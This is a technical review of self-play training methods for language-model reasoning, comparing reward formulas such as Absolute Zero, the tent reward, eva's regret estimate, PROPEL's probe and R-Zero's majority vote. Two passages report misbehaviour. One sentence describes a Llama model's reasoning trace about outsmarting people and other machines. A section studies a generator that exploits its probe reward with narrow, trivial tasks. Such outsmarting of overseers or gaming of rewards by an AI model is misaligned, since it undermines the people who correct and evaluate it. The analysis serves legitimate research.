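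The reward formula only affects what the generator writes later. It doesn't filter the learner's training data, because every valid task goes into the store and can be used for training, even if its reward was zero.

When Absolute Zero updates the learner, it compares each answer's reward with the average for that type of task, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of other answers to the same question. A question that the learner always gets wrong can therefore still change the model in Absolute Zero, but if every wrong answer earns the same reward, the changes cancel out on average.

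### Results, and how much the generator's training added

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the general model and one specialised for code, and tested both on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives their average scores alongside those of two of the strongest competing models that other groups had trained on curated problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the same general model, but CodeR1 started from a version already trained to follow instructions, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the training data.

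| Model | Curated training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, before training | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General model, Absolute Zero | none | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Code model, before training | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code model, Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 in coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000, mostly in mathematics and science | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

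The code model had the highest overall average of the 7B models compared. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points after training only on code tasks, though several models trained on mathematics problems still scored higher in that subject. Overall gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3B code model to 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for a 14B. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated mathematics problems. The Llama model also produced a reasoning trace about outsmarting people and other machines, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

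These results come from the whole system. To measure the effect of training the generator, Zhao and colleagues ran a version in which the model still wrote tasks but was trained only to answer them. In a second test, they removed the earlier tasks from the generator's prompt. Both tests used the general 7B model.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
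| Generator not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier tasks in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The full method gained 7.0 points, and 5.6 of these remained when the generator wasn't trained. The generator's reward affects results only through the generator's training, so the reward accounts for about a fifth of the gain in this comparison. Showing the generator earlier tasks and telling it to write something different added more, at 3.0 points.

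Even the 1.4 points are uncertain. Two of the mathematics benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 questions each, so one extra correct answer adds about 0.6 to the mathematics average. The 2.4-point difference in mathematics equals about four such answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other when one model is trained in both, which would hide some of the benefit of a better generator.

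They also tried adding rewards for the generator based on how complex its programs were and how much they differed from earlier ones. Neither type helped much.

### Replacing Absolute Zero's reward with the tent

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested the shape of the reward by replacing the generator's reward in the Absolute Zero code with the tent reward. They expected this to help because earlier work had found that questions with a pass rate near 0.5 give GRPO-style training its strongest signal, but final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The randomness of the model's output, which they tracked to see whether the model was still exploring, hardly changed.

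The paper tests code models with 3B and 7B parameters, but it doesn't say which size this test used or how many times the team ran it. The 2% drop is about as large as the benefit Zhao and colleagues found from training the generator at all. Without repeated runs, the drop could easily be chance. Still, the test is evidence against a large improvement from aiming for a pass rate of 0.5 in this system.

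The two formulas may also have given the generator similar incentives for much of the run. They are proportional above p = 0.5, and Absolute Zero rescales rewards before each update, so doubling the rewards makes little difference. The results could differ much only if the generator wrote many questions that the learner usually failed. A useful comparison would therefore report the spread of pass rates along with the final accuracy.

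Chae and colleagues measured difficulty in a separate test, using 800 deduction questions from different stages of training. Later questions were harder for both the trained 7B model and the original one. This is consistent with a reward of 1-p but doesn't show that the reward caused it, because the generator also kept seeing examples of its own earlier tasks.

Chae and colleagues conclude that R-Zero's gains must come from parts of the system other than the tent reward. Benchmark comparisons can't settle whether they are right. In tests by Yu and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, R-Zero averaged 53.7 over nine benchmarks and Absolute Zero averaged 52.8, up from 49.9 before training. This ranking is the reverse of the one in the direct test, but the two systems differ in more than their rewards, since R-Zero writes a different kind of question and has no executor to check answers. Yu and colleagues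 also ran R-Zero themselves but took Absolute Zero's scores from another paper.

Rutherford and colleagues had clearer evidence on the formula's shape. A score close to Absolute Zero's formula matched the performance of p(1-p) in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid, so the best shape seems to depend on the tasks.

Absolute Zero's formula and the tent both give B no reward, so neither encourages the generator to write questions that the learner can't already solve some of the time. Chae and colleagues found that the trained models did better than the original ones when each had a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the original models caught up and slightly overtook them, though their lead wasn't statistically significant. This is consistent with training making existing solutions more reliable without adding many new ones. However, other researchers have found the same pattern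 after training on fixed problem sets, so the generator's reward is probably not the main cause.

### Language Self-Play: rewarding low scores on graded answers

Language Self-Play keeps the minimax reward that Absolute Zero modifies. It grades answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Besides the penalty for drifting from the original model, two parts of the design are meant to keep the instructions sensible.

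- The generator's prompt tells it not to request anything that a language model can't do.
- The full version adds a quality score to the rewards of both roles. The original model reads each instruction and answer and gives one point for each of seven criteria that they meet.

These measures work better against meaningless instructions than against impossible ones. Only two of the seven criteria apply to the instruction, one for whether the task is identifiable and one for whether it is clearly stated. A well-worded request for something impossible can earn both points. The other five apply to the answer, so an impossible request loses points only if its answer looks incomplete or unhelpful.

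The examples, such as the submarine powered by a scuba tank, show the same weakness. At 1,500 iterations, despite the rule in the prompt, the generator asked for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, with a working compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The learner replied that this was "extremely challenging, if not impossible" and wrote a toy version.

The learner can still improve from such a request because grades aren't limited to 0 and 1. One answer may explain the problem clearly and propose a simpler project, while another invents an unworkable design. If the reward model grades the first higher, the comparison gives the learner a training signal.

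The quality score made little difference when training started from the original model. The full version won 40.6% of comparisons, against 40.1% for pure minimax. The score mattered more when Kuba and colleagues started from a model already trained on Alpaca. The full version raised that model's win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, while pure minimax lowered it to 40.0%. Most of the improvement was in open-ended conversation, and results got worse on a set of typical chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues think this happened because the generated instructions were too orderly and uniform.

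### eva: regret from graded answers

A system with graded answers can also estimate regret. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) presents eva (Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play), which trains a model on preferences. A prompt might ask for advice or an essay, and no program can mark the answer right or wrong. There is therefore no pass rate p, so 1-p, the tent and p(1-p) are undefined.

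The learner's side of regret is easy to estimate here by averaging the grades of a few sampled answers. For the best possible policy, eva substitutes the highest grade in the same sample:

estimated regret = highest grade - average grade.

This is the version for online training, where the model keeps writing new answers as it learns. For offline training, where each round uses a batch of answers written beforehand, eva subtracts the lowest grade instead of the average. Ye and colleagues chose between the two based on experimental results. The offline version is also easy to interpret because the learner trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-graded answers, and the gap is the difference in grade within each pair.

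If grades are only 1 or 0, the online formula is the same as Absolute Zero's reward, giving 1-p when at least one answer succeeds and 0 when all fail. The offline formula gives 1 for any mix of successes and failures and 0 otherwise, which is the flat score that beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav. The learner's best answer plays the role of PAIRED's antagonist.

Here are four prompts with four graded answers each:

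| Prompt | Grades | Average | Highest minus average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.175 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Language Self-Play's minimax reward is highest for prompt 1, where every answer is poor. Both of eva's formulas give prompt 1 a score of 0 and score prompt 2 highest. For prompt 3, where the learner usually does well but gave one poor answer, eva's offline formula gives the same score as for prompt 2, while the other formula gives a lower one.

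eva doesn't train its generator on this score. Ye and colleagues warn that directly maximising regret could make training unstable, so they use a procedure closer to ACCEL's.

1. The learner answers each prompt several times, and a reward model grades the answers.
2. The program samples prompts with probability proportional to the gap.
3. A language model rewrites the sampled prompts, making some more demanding and turning others into new prompts on related subjects.
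4. The learner trains on the rewritten prompts, and the cycle repeats.

Ye and colleagues tested eva on Gemma-2-9B, starting with 10,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback collection. In the offline experiments, they first trained the model on these prompts with one of four preference-training methods. They then trained it again on either prompts rewritten by eva or new, mostly human-written prompts from UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries.

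| Training method | After one round | Second round with eva | Second round with new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

The rewritten prompts did at least as well as new human ones with every method. The gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0, a broader test of following instructions, where eva added between 0.3 and 2.2 points. In online training with RLOO, eva raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 52.6% to 62.4%, about the same as ordinary training achieved with six times as many human prompts.

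Much of this improvement comes from rewriting prompts at all. Ye and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment with different rules for choosing which prompts to rewrite:

| Prompts more likely to be chosen | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% |
| All equally likely | 57.5% |
| Wide gap, highest minus lowest | 60.1% |
| Wide gap, highest minus average | 60.0% |
| High average grade | 58.5% |
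| Low average grade | 56.7% |
| High variance of grades | 54.8% |
| Narrow gap | 52.3% |

Choosing prompts at random accounts for 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained, and favouring wide gaps adds the other 2.6. Favouring low average grades, the rule closest to minimax, did slightly worse than choosing at random. The gap was also useful without any rewriting, since training again on prompts sampled by their gaps reached 55.3%.

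Variance did worse than random choice, which is surprising because it usually rises and falls with the gap. It is also the natural extension of p(1-p) to graded answers, and Rutherford and colleagues had suggested it for that purpose. One possible reason for the poor result is that variance squares the differences. If one prompt's grades are twice as spread out as another's, it is twice as likely to be chosen by gap but four times as likely by variance, so variance concentrates training on fewer prompts. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because the comparison gives only one result per rule.

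### Why a wide gap may not mean a useful prompt

A wide gap means that the learner's answers got different grades, but it isn't evidence that the learner can improve unless the best answer is better for a reason that training can reinforce.

Some of the gap comes from errors in grading. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the reward model's grades vary randomly around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest and lowest grades would differ by about 0.2 on average. Prompts that the reward model grades inconsistently therefore look promising, and training on them teaches the learner to imitate whichever answer happened to get the highest grade.

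The reward model can also be consistently wrong. If it overrated Python code, as the one in Language Self-Play did, a single Python answer to a cooking question could create a wide gap and make eva favour the prompt. Training would then close the gap by making the answers worse.

A correct best answer may also be a lucky guess. If a prompt asks for an obscure date that the model never learned, one guess in four might be right. Rewarding that guess could teach the model the date, but it wouldn't help with other dates. Prompt 3 in the table has a different problem. The learner already answers it well most of the time, but a single bad answer makes the gap wide.

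A narrow gap can be misleading too. If all the sampled answers are poor, as with prompt 1, the estimate is 0 even if a much better answer exists, which is the same problem as in task B. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the best possible policy with the best sampled answer biases the estimate, and they expect the bias to shrink as the learner improves.

The rewriting step adds another uncertainty. ACCEL scores an edited level before the learner trains on it. Offline eva measures the gap on the original prompt, then trains on the rewritten version without checking that the rewritten version's gap is also wide. A rewrite that adds three more requirements to a prompt may turn a task like D into one like B.

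Better grading should help with several of these problems, and eva's gains on AlpacaEval increased with the quality of the reward model. Zhao and colleagues call the reward model eva's main bottleneck, because such models are unreliable on reasoning tasks. Ye and colleagues kept their reward model fixed throughout training and warn that eva can produce prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. They suggest continuing to train the reward model as the prompts change, but didn't test this.

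## Estimating a pass rate from a few attempts

A program estimates the pass rate p by having the learner attempt a task n times, counting the successes k, and putting k/n into the reward formula. If the true pass rate is 0.5, eight attempts give exactly four successes only 27% of the time. They give at most two or at least six 29% of the time, which puts the estimate off by 0.25 or more.

Eight attempts is a common choice for language models. Absolute Zero and *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a study of a similar system, both use eight. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes Absolute Zero's formula, with the pass rate estimated from a few attempts, as a common difficulty reward.

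### How the number of attempts sets the target

Absolute Zero's reward is 1 - k/n, or 0 if the attempts all succeed or all fail. Since k/n averages p, the reward would average 1-p without the exceptions. The exception for k = n changes nothing, because 1 - k/n is already 0 there. The exception for k = 0 removes a reward of 1, and this happens with probability (1-p)^n. So

expected reward = (1-p) - (1-p)^n.

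PAIRED's estimate has the same expected value when its antagonist is exactly as good as the learner. Setting the derivative to zero gives n(1-p)^(n-1) = 1, so the expected value peaks at p = 1 - n^(-1/(n-1)).

| Attempts n | Pass rate with the highest expected reward | Expected reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

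A designer might raise the number of attempts from 8 to 64 just to measure pass rates more accurately. The change would also move the generator's target from questions the learner solves about one time in four to questions it solves about one time in sixteen.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse this effect for a model that plants bugs in real code and then repairs them. The reward for a valid bug is 1 - 1.8k/n, or -0.8 if the repair attempts all succeed or all fail. The expected reward is 1.8 times the expression above, minus 0.8, so it peaks at the same pass rate. For eight attempts, they report a peak "around 0.2", but the exact value is 0.26.

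Learnability behaves differently. The variance of k/n is p(1-p)/n, so the average of (k/n)² is p² + p(1-p)/n. Subtracting this from p gives the expected value of the estimated learnability:

p(1-p) × (n-1)/n.

With eight attempts, every task's expected score shrinks by an eighth, so the ranking of tasks and the peak at a pass rate of 0.5 stay the same. The next table compares the four formulas from the previous section. Each cell gives the reward for the exact pass rate, then the average reward with eight attempts.

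| Pass rate p | Absolute Zero | Tent | 4p(1-p) | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 → 0.13 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 → 0.47 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.28 → 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 → 0.65 | 0.50 → 0.48 | 0.75 → 0.66 | 0.82 → 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1.00 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 0.91 |

Estimating pass rates from samples changes the order of the tasks only under Absolute Zero's formula. Using the true pass rates, task C (p = 0.1) earns nearly twice as much as task D (p = 0.5), but with estimates from eight attempts, task C earns slightly less.

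A designer who wants a target pass rate below 0.5 that depends less on the number of attempts, n, can use a reward of the form p^a × (1-p)^b. Wei and colleagues note that the expected reward peaks at a pass rate near a/(a+b), and that the peak moves closer to this value as n grows. With a = 1 and b = 3, for example, the target is about 0.25.

### A single lucky success

Suppose the learner solves a question 2% of the time. Its chance of solving the question at least once in eight attempts is 1 - 0.98⁸, or about 15%. A single success gives an estimated pass rate of 0.125 and a reward of 0.875 under Absolute Zero's formula, the highest possible with eight attempts. If all eight attempts fail, which happens about 85% of the time, the reward is 0.

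These questions earn only 0.13 on average, but each training update uses a small number of rewards. If a generator trained with GRPO writes a group of eight such questions, there is a 73% chance that an attempt on at least one of them will succeed. Training then usually makes the lucky question more likely and the others less likely, although all eight are equally hard.

A lucky success can also look like progress. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives an exact test for this. Suppose the learner fails all n attempts at a problem, then trains and succeeds c times in another n. If its pass rate hasn't changed, the chance that all c successes would fall in the second round is

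C(n, c) / C(2n, c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c attempts from n. For a single success, this is 50% however large n is. With eight attempts per round, it's 10% for three successes and 4% for four. The paper used 256 attempts per round, where five successes bring it down to 3%. After two passes through the training data, its model had solved 70 of the 265 problems that it never solved at the start, but any that it solved only once are weak evidence of a new ability.

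### What a filter lets through

Many systems use the estimated pass rate to filter tasks. Suppose a filter keeps tasks with three to seven successes in ten attempts, and the generator has written 900 tasks with a true pass rate of p = 0.1 and 100 with p = 0.5. On average, the filter keeps 7.0% of the tasks with p = 0.1 and 89% of those with p = 0.5, which is about 63 and 89 tasks. About 41% of the tasks it keeps are therefore too hard.

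The filter is unlikely to accept any one hard task, but it still accepts 63 of them because hard tasks outnumber suitable ones by nine to one. The estimates don't reveal these mistakes, because the 63 tasks averaged 3.2 successes in ten attempts. On ten new attempts, they would average only 1. Rutherford and colleagues ran their learners a second time on each learner's worst levels for the same reason.

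One remedy is to make new attempts on the selected tasks and judge them by the new results. Retesting only the tasks with results near the edge of the band takes fewer attempts. In this example, 63 of the 152 tasks kept had exactly three successes, and 52 of those 63 have p = 0.1. The table compares these two remedies with doubling the attempts on every task and keeping those with 6 to 14 successes in 20.

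| Procedure | Total attempts | Kept at p = 0.1 | Kept at p = 0.5 | Share too hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts per task | 10,000 | 63 | 89 | 41% |
| Ten more on tasks with exactly three successes | 10,630 | 15 | 88 | 15% |
| Ten more on every task kept | 11,520 | 4 | 79 | 5% |
| Twenty attempts per task | 20,000 | 10 | 96 | 10% |

Repeating the attempts on every task that passes the filter takes about 15% more attempts and removes most of the hard tasks, but also ten suitable ones. Suitable tasks near the edge of the band are more likely to be removed. A task with p = 0.3 belongs in a band from 0.3 to 0.7, but it passes the filter only 62% of the time, and twice in a row only 38% of the time.

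The number of problems a procedure keeps can depend on how it combines several yes-or-no labels. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) started with 292 mathematics problems that their model solved at most 10% of the time. An earlier study's rule excluded any problem that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, which left 74. Excluding only those that earned no reward in all five runs left 228.

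They also compared two ways to use 128 attempts per problem. The first counted all the successes together, and the second split the attempts into four blocks of 32 and required the same label from each block. They repeated each procedure and measured agreement between the resulting lists as the number of problems on both divided by the number on either. Agreement was 0.88 with the single count and 0.79 with the four blocks.

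GRPO also in effect filters out groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, because they don't change the model. For a question with a true pass rate of 0.1 and eight attempts per group, the average pass rate in the remaining groups is 0.18, so the model seems to do better on the question than it does. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, in these groups, correct answers to hard questions get too small an advantage on average, and wrong answers to easy questions get too small a penalty.

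### How many attempts are enough

The standard error of an estimated pass rate is √(p(1-p)/n), where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of attempts. For a task with p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 after eight attempts and 0.05 after 100. Finding out that a very hard task is solvable takes even more attempts. If p = 0.02, the learner needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

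Chakma and colleagues calculated how many attempts a difficulty label needs before it can be reproduced. They used 1,023 problems from the MATH collection and a model with half a billion parameters, and called a problem difficult if its observed pass rate was at most 0.1. Two independent rounds should give lists that agree as follows:

| Attempts per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
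| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are extrapolated, since the team had data for only 128 attempts. Before testing 40 and 64 attempts, the team predicted values of 0.81 and 0.84. The measured values were 0.85 and 0.87, both within the predicted ranges. The figures apply only to this model, problem set and threshold, because most of the disagreement comes from problems whose pass rate is close to the threshold.

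The number of attempts also changes how many successes the threshold allows. With eight attempts, one success is a 12.5% pass rate, so only problems with no successes count as difficult, whereas with ten attempts, a problem with one success also counts.

A record of no successes is also weak evidence that a task is impossible. Of 218 problems excluded because they had earned no reward in training, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts. Those 116 were examples of task B that had looked like task A because the model had attempted them only a few times.

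Long attempts take a lot of computing time. In the bug-repair system, Wei and colleagues used 448 of their 512 graphics processors to generate attempts and the other 64 to update the model. One attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. If each takes 20 minutes, eight attempts at each of 256 new bugs take about 680 hours of running time, divided among the available machines.

But more accurate pass rates may not improve training much. Wei and colleagues compared their reward with one that ignored the pass rate and checked only whether the bug was valid. Using the pass rate gave a slight, "largely negligible" advantage. They suggest that the pass rate is a weak, noisy signal, and that a single number gives the generator little information about why a bug was hard. With eight attempts, the expected reward also varies little near its peak. Under Absolute Zero's formula, any pass rate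 from about 0.16 to 0.39 gives at least 90% of the maximum.

Chakma and colleagues tested the effect on training by removing two sets of difficult problems. Removing one set cut the usable training signal by about 5%, and removing the other cut it by about 28%, but the models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. This suggests that noisy difficulty labels do less damage to training than to claims about individual problems. However, the experiment was too small to detect differences of that size, so the choice of which set to remove could still matter.

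### Scores that go out of date

Even an accurate pass rate describes the learner only at the time of the attempts. Suppose the learner solves a question 20% of the time, and training later raises this to 60%. A stored score of p(1-p) would still be based on 0.2. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) notes that with a large dataset, the learner may improve substantially before it returns to the same question, which would make the stored estimate out of date.

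Adding old attempts to new ones reduces noise but introduces bias. In this example, eight new attempts give an estimate centred on the correct 0.6, with a standard error of 0.17. Combining them with the eight old attempts reduces the standard error to 0.11 but shifts the centre to 0.4, so the typical error, counting both noise and bias, rises from 0.17 to 0.23.

Prioritized level replay handles ageing scores with its staleness term, while Sampling For Learnability makes new attempts every round. Several methods for language models try to avoid these extra attempts by predicting the current pass rate. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) predicts it from earlier results before each training step. *ThinkPrior* (2026) describes GRESO, a method that uses a question's past rewards to predict when its attempts will all get the same reward again. GRESO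 still tries such questions occasionally, since the learner may have improved.

These predictions work best for a fixed set of questions that the learner attempts repeatedly. A newly generated question has no earlier results. Before the learner has any results, ThinkPrior chooses questions using information from other sources. It then adds the learner's results as they arrive.

### Predicting the result from activations: PROPEL

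Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, train a task generator without having the learner attempt its tasks during training. Their method, PROPEL, predicts whether a task has the right difficulty using a probe, a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations (the numbers its network calculates as it processes a text).

1. Before any reinforcement learning, the generator writes a large pool of tasks, and the learner attempts each one eight times.
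2. The program labels a task useful if the learner solved it one, two or three times.
3. A frozen copy of the original generator reads each task, and the probe learns to predict the label from the copy's activations.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator. Each valid new task earns the probe's raw score, which is higher the more likely the probe rates the task to be useful. An invalid task earns -0.2.

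The band of one to three successes in eight follows the analysis by Wei and colleagues. The labels are noisy because each comes from only eight attempts. A task with a pass rate of 0.02 gets the useful label 15% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.5 gets it 36% of the time. But the probe learns from thousands of labels, so a lucky success on one task has little effect on the rewards.

Wolf and colleagues tested PROPEL on mathematics problems, on code tasks like Absolute Zero's induction tasks, and on bugs planted in real software. Software attempts are slow, so the learner made only three per bug, and a bug counted as useful if one or two succeeded. The probes weren't very accurate. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on useful tasks and their accuracy on other tasks, was between 0.59 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5.

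The share of useful tasks still rose in every test. The team measured this share from the learner's attempts at new tasks from the trained generator, not from the probe's scores.

| Tasks and learner | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 3B learner | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Code, 7B learner | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics, 3B learner | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics, 7B learner | 16.6% | 27.9% |
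| Software bugs, projects used in training | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Software bugs, new projects | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The mathematics figures include only problems on which two larger models agreed on the answer in all four of their attempts. Some of the gain in code came from writing fewer invalid tasks. With the 3B learner, the share of valid tasks rose from 67% to 91%. Among valid tasks, the useful share rose from about 15% to 22%.

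Both software results are less certain than the others, because they come from a single training run and fairly few bugs. The percentages represent 22 of 101 bugs before training and 81 of 304 after on projects used in training, and 6 of 61 and 29 of 148 on new projects. Chance could account for either difference. On new projects, the share of bugs that the learner always fixed fell from 72% to 20%, but the share that it never fixed rose from 18% to 61%. Some of the bugs it never fixed may not be too hard, because a bug with a pass rate of 0.2 would go unfixed in three attempts about half the time.

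For comparison, the team also trained a generator on the 3B learner's real results on the code tasks. This took about 53,700 attempts and raised the share of useful tasks to 14.0%. PROPEL reached 20.0% with about 22,600 attempts, all made before the generator's training began, possibly because the probe gives every valid task a graded score, while eight real attempts give only a noisy yes or no.

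### Does the generator learn to fool the probe?

A generator trained on a probe's predictions may find tasks that score well without being useful. PROPEL prevents one form of this by taking the activations from a frozen copy, so the generator can change its reward only by writing a different task, not by changing its own activations. Wolf and colleagues looked for other forms by testing new tasks on the real learner and measuring how varied the tasks were.

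With the 3B learner, about 71% of the trained generator's code tasks were valid but outside the target band. Its tasks had also become much less varied. The most common topic, putting things in order, made up 74% of them, compared with 32% for the most common topic before training. One task sorts a list, calculates running totals and returns the last one, which is just the sum of the list. The learner solved it in two of eight attempts, so it counts as useful.

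The team then collected false positives, valid tasks that the probe had rated useful but that fell outside the band when the real learner attempted them. They trained a second probe to reject these tasks and gave the generator the lower of the two probes' scores. The most common topic fell back to 32% of tasks, and the useful share was 15.3%, still well above the original 10.1%. This result comes from a single run.

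The second probe was easy to exploit when used alone. The generator switched to very simple text-manipulation tasks, and the learner solved 89% of them on all eight attempts. Only 1.8% were useful, a smaller share than before training. Taking the lower score of two probes trained to predict usefulness helped less with variety. The most common topic still made up 69% of tasks.

Wolf and colleagues didn't test whether training on PROPEL's tasks improves learners. They kept the learner fixed in all their experiments, so the results show only that the generator writes more tasks in the chosen band for that version of the learner. If the learner trained on those tasks, its pass rates would change, and the probe would need retraining on labels from new attempts. The team leaves open how to train the generator and the learner together without making both unstable.

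## Using majority vote when there is no answer key

A mathematics question in plain English doesn't come with a program that returns its answer. Without such a program, many systems have the learner answer the question several times and use its most common answer as the label. The share of answers that match the label then replaces the pass rate. This share measures agreement, though papers often call it accuracy.

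Agreement equals the pass rate only when the most common answer is correct. The table shows ten possible answers to each of several tasks and the tent reward calculated from their agreement.

| Task | The ten answers | True pass rate | Agreement | Tent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, with a confident error | 10 share one error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, with scattered errors | 1 correct, 2 share one error, 7 all different | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
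| C, with a common error | 1 correct, 5 share one error, 4 all different | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C, with a dominant error | 1 correct, 9 share one error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| D | 5 correct, 5 all different | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E | 10 correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F: "What is 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2)?" | 5 give 1, 5 give 9 | undefined | 0.5 | 1 |

The three versions of C have the same pass rate, but their rewards range from 0.2 to 1 because the wrong answers cluster differently.

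F earns the full reward, as D does, even though F has no correct answer. The vote still produces a label, so if the answers split six to four, training makes the learner give the six-vote answer more often. Chance therefore decides which reading of the brackets the learner adopts. A generator can earn the maximum reward by writing unclear questions, much as a minimax adversary can by making the goal unreachable.

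The opposite error affects the first row. When the learner always gives the same wrong answer, B looks the same as the mastered task E. The generator gets no reward for the question, so it stops proposing it, and the learner keeps making the mistake.

*Tempo-Zero* (2026) could measure both kinds of mislabelling because a program computes the correct answers to its questions about videos. Majority voting over eight answers would have mislabelled 52.5% of 7,420 groups. In 26.3% of the groups, at least one answer was correct but lost the vote. In another 14.8%, all eight answers agreed on the same wrong option. The questions were multiple-choice, so wrong answers can coincide more easily than in open-ended mathematics.

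Using several models can expose errors that one model makes consistently. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a reward for questions on which three learners' majority answers are not all the same. Two are the same Qwen model with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a Llama model. If both Qwen learners always answer A and Llama always answers B, the disagreement score is 0.58 out of 1.

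The method raised the average on three competition mathematics benchmarks from 44.35 to 45.69, but it also had one more round of generator training than the baseline. The extra reward doesn't help with F either, since models that read the brackets differently would also disagree about F.

### R-Zero: a generator and a learner without an answer key

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with no training questions and two copies of one base model. One copy becomes the generator and the other the learner. Each round has four steps.

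1. The generator writes mathematics questions, and the learner answers each one ten times without training. The generator then trains with GRPO on the tent reward minus a repetition penalty.
2. The trained generator writes 8,000 new questions, and the learner answers each of these ten times.
3. The program keeps a question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one.
4. The learner trains on these questions for 15 GRPO steps. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the label from the vote and 0 otherwise.

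To calculate the repetition penalty, the program groups questions that share many word sequences, then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If 32 of 128 questions are near copies of one another, the penalty for each is 0.25, so a question with an even split gets a reward of 0.75 instead of 1. The total reward can't go below 0.

Huang and colleagues justify the target of 0.5 with a mathematical bound. The KL divergence between the learner and the best policy is at least p(1-p)/(2β²), where β controls how strongly training favours varied answers. This bound is highest at p = 0.5. But the learner is rewarded for matching the vote, so the "best" policy is the one that best reproduces the learner's own most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The bound is therefore as high for F as for D.

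The team compared the full method with a version in which the learner trained on questions from an untrained generator. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Untrained generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

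Training the generator accounted for 4.9 of the 7.4 points Qwen3-4B gained, but only 1.6 of the 5.1 points Qwen3-8B gained. In Absolute Zero, where Python checks the answers, it accounted for about a fifth of the gain.

The paper's tables give three slightly different final averages for the 4B model (49.93, 49.07 and 49.12), and the individual benchmark scores average 49.93. The discrepancy is small compared with the benefit of training the generator, but larger than the improvement between some rounds.

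*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a gain from R-Zero, which raised Qwen3-4B from 53.0 to 60.6 on a different set of five mathematics benchmarks. So training on these labels can help, even though many of them are wrong.

Huang and colleagues also removed the repetition penalty and the filter in separate runs with Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
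|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.57 | 26.34 |
| Full method | 49.07 | 31.15 |
| No repetition penalty | 45.76 | 28.73 |
| No filter | 47.35 | 26.69 |

Without the filter, the model kept most of its gain in mathematics but almost none in general reasoning. Removing the repetition penalty lowered mathematics performance more than removing the filter did.

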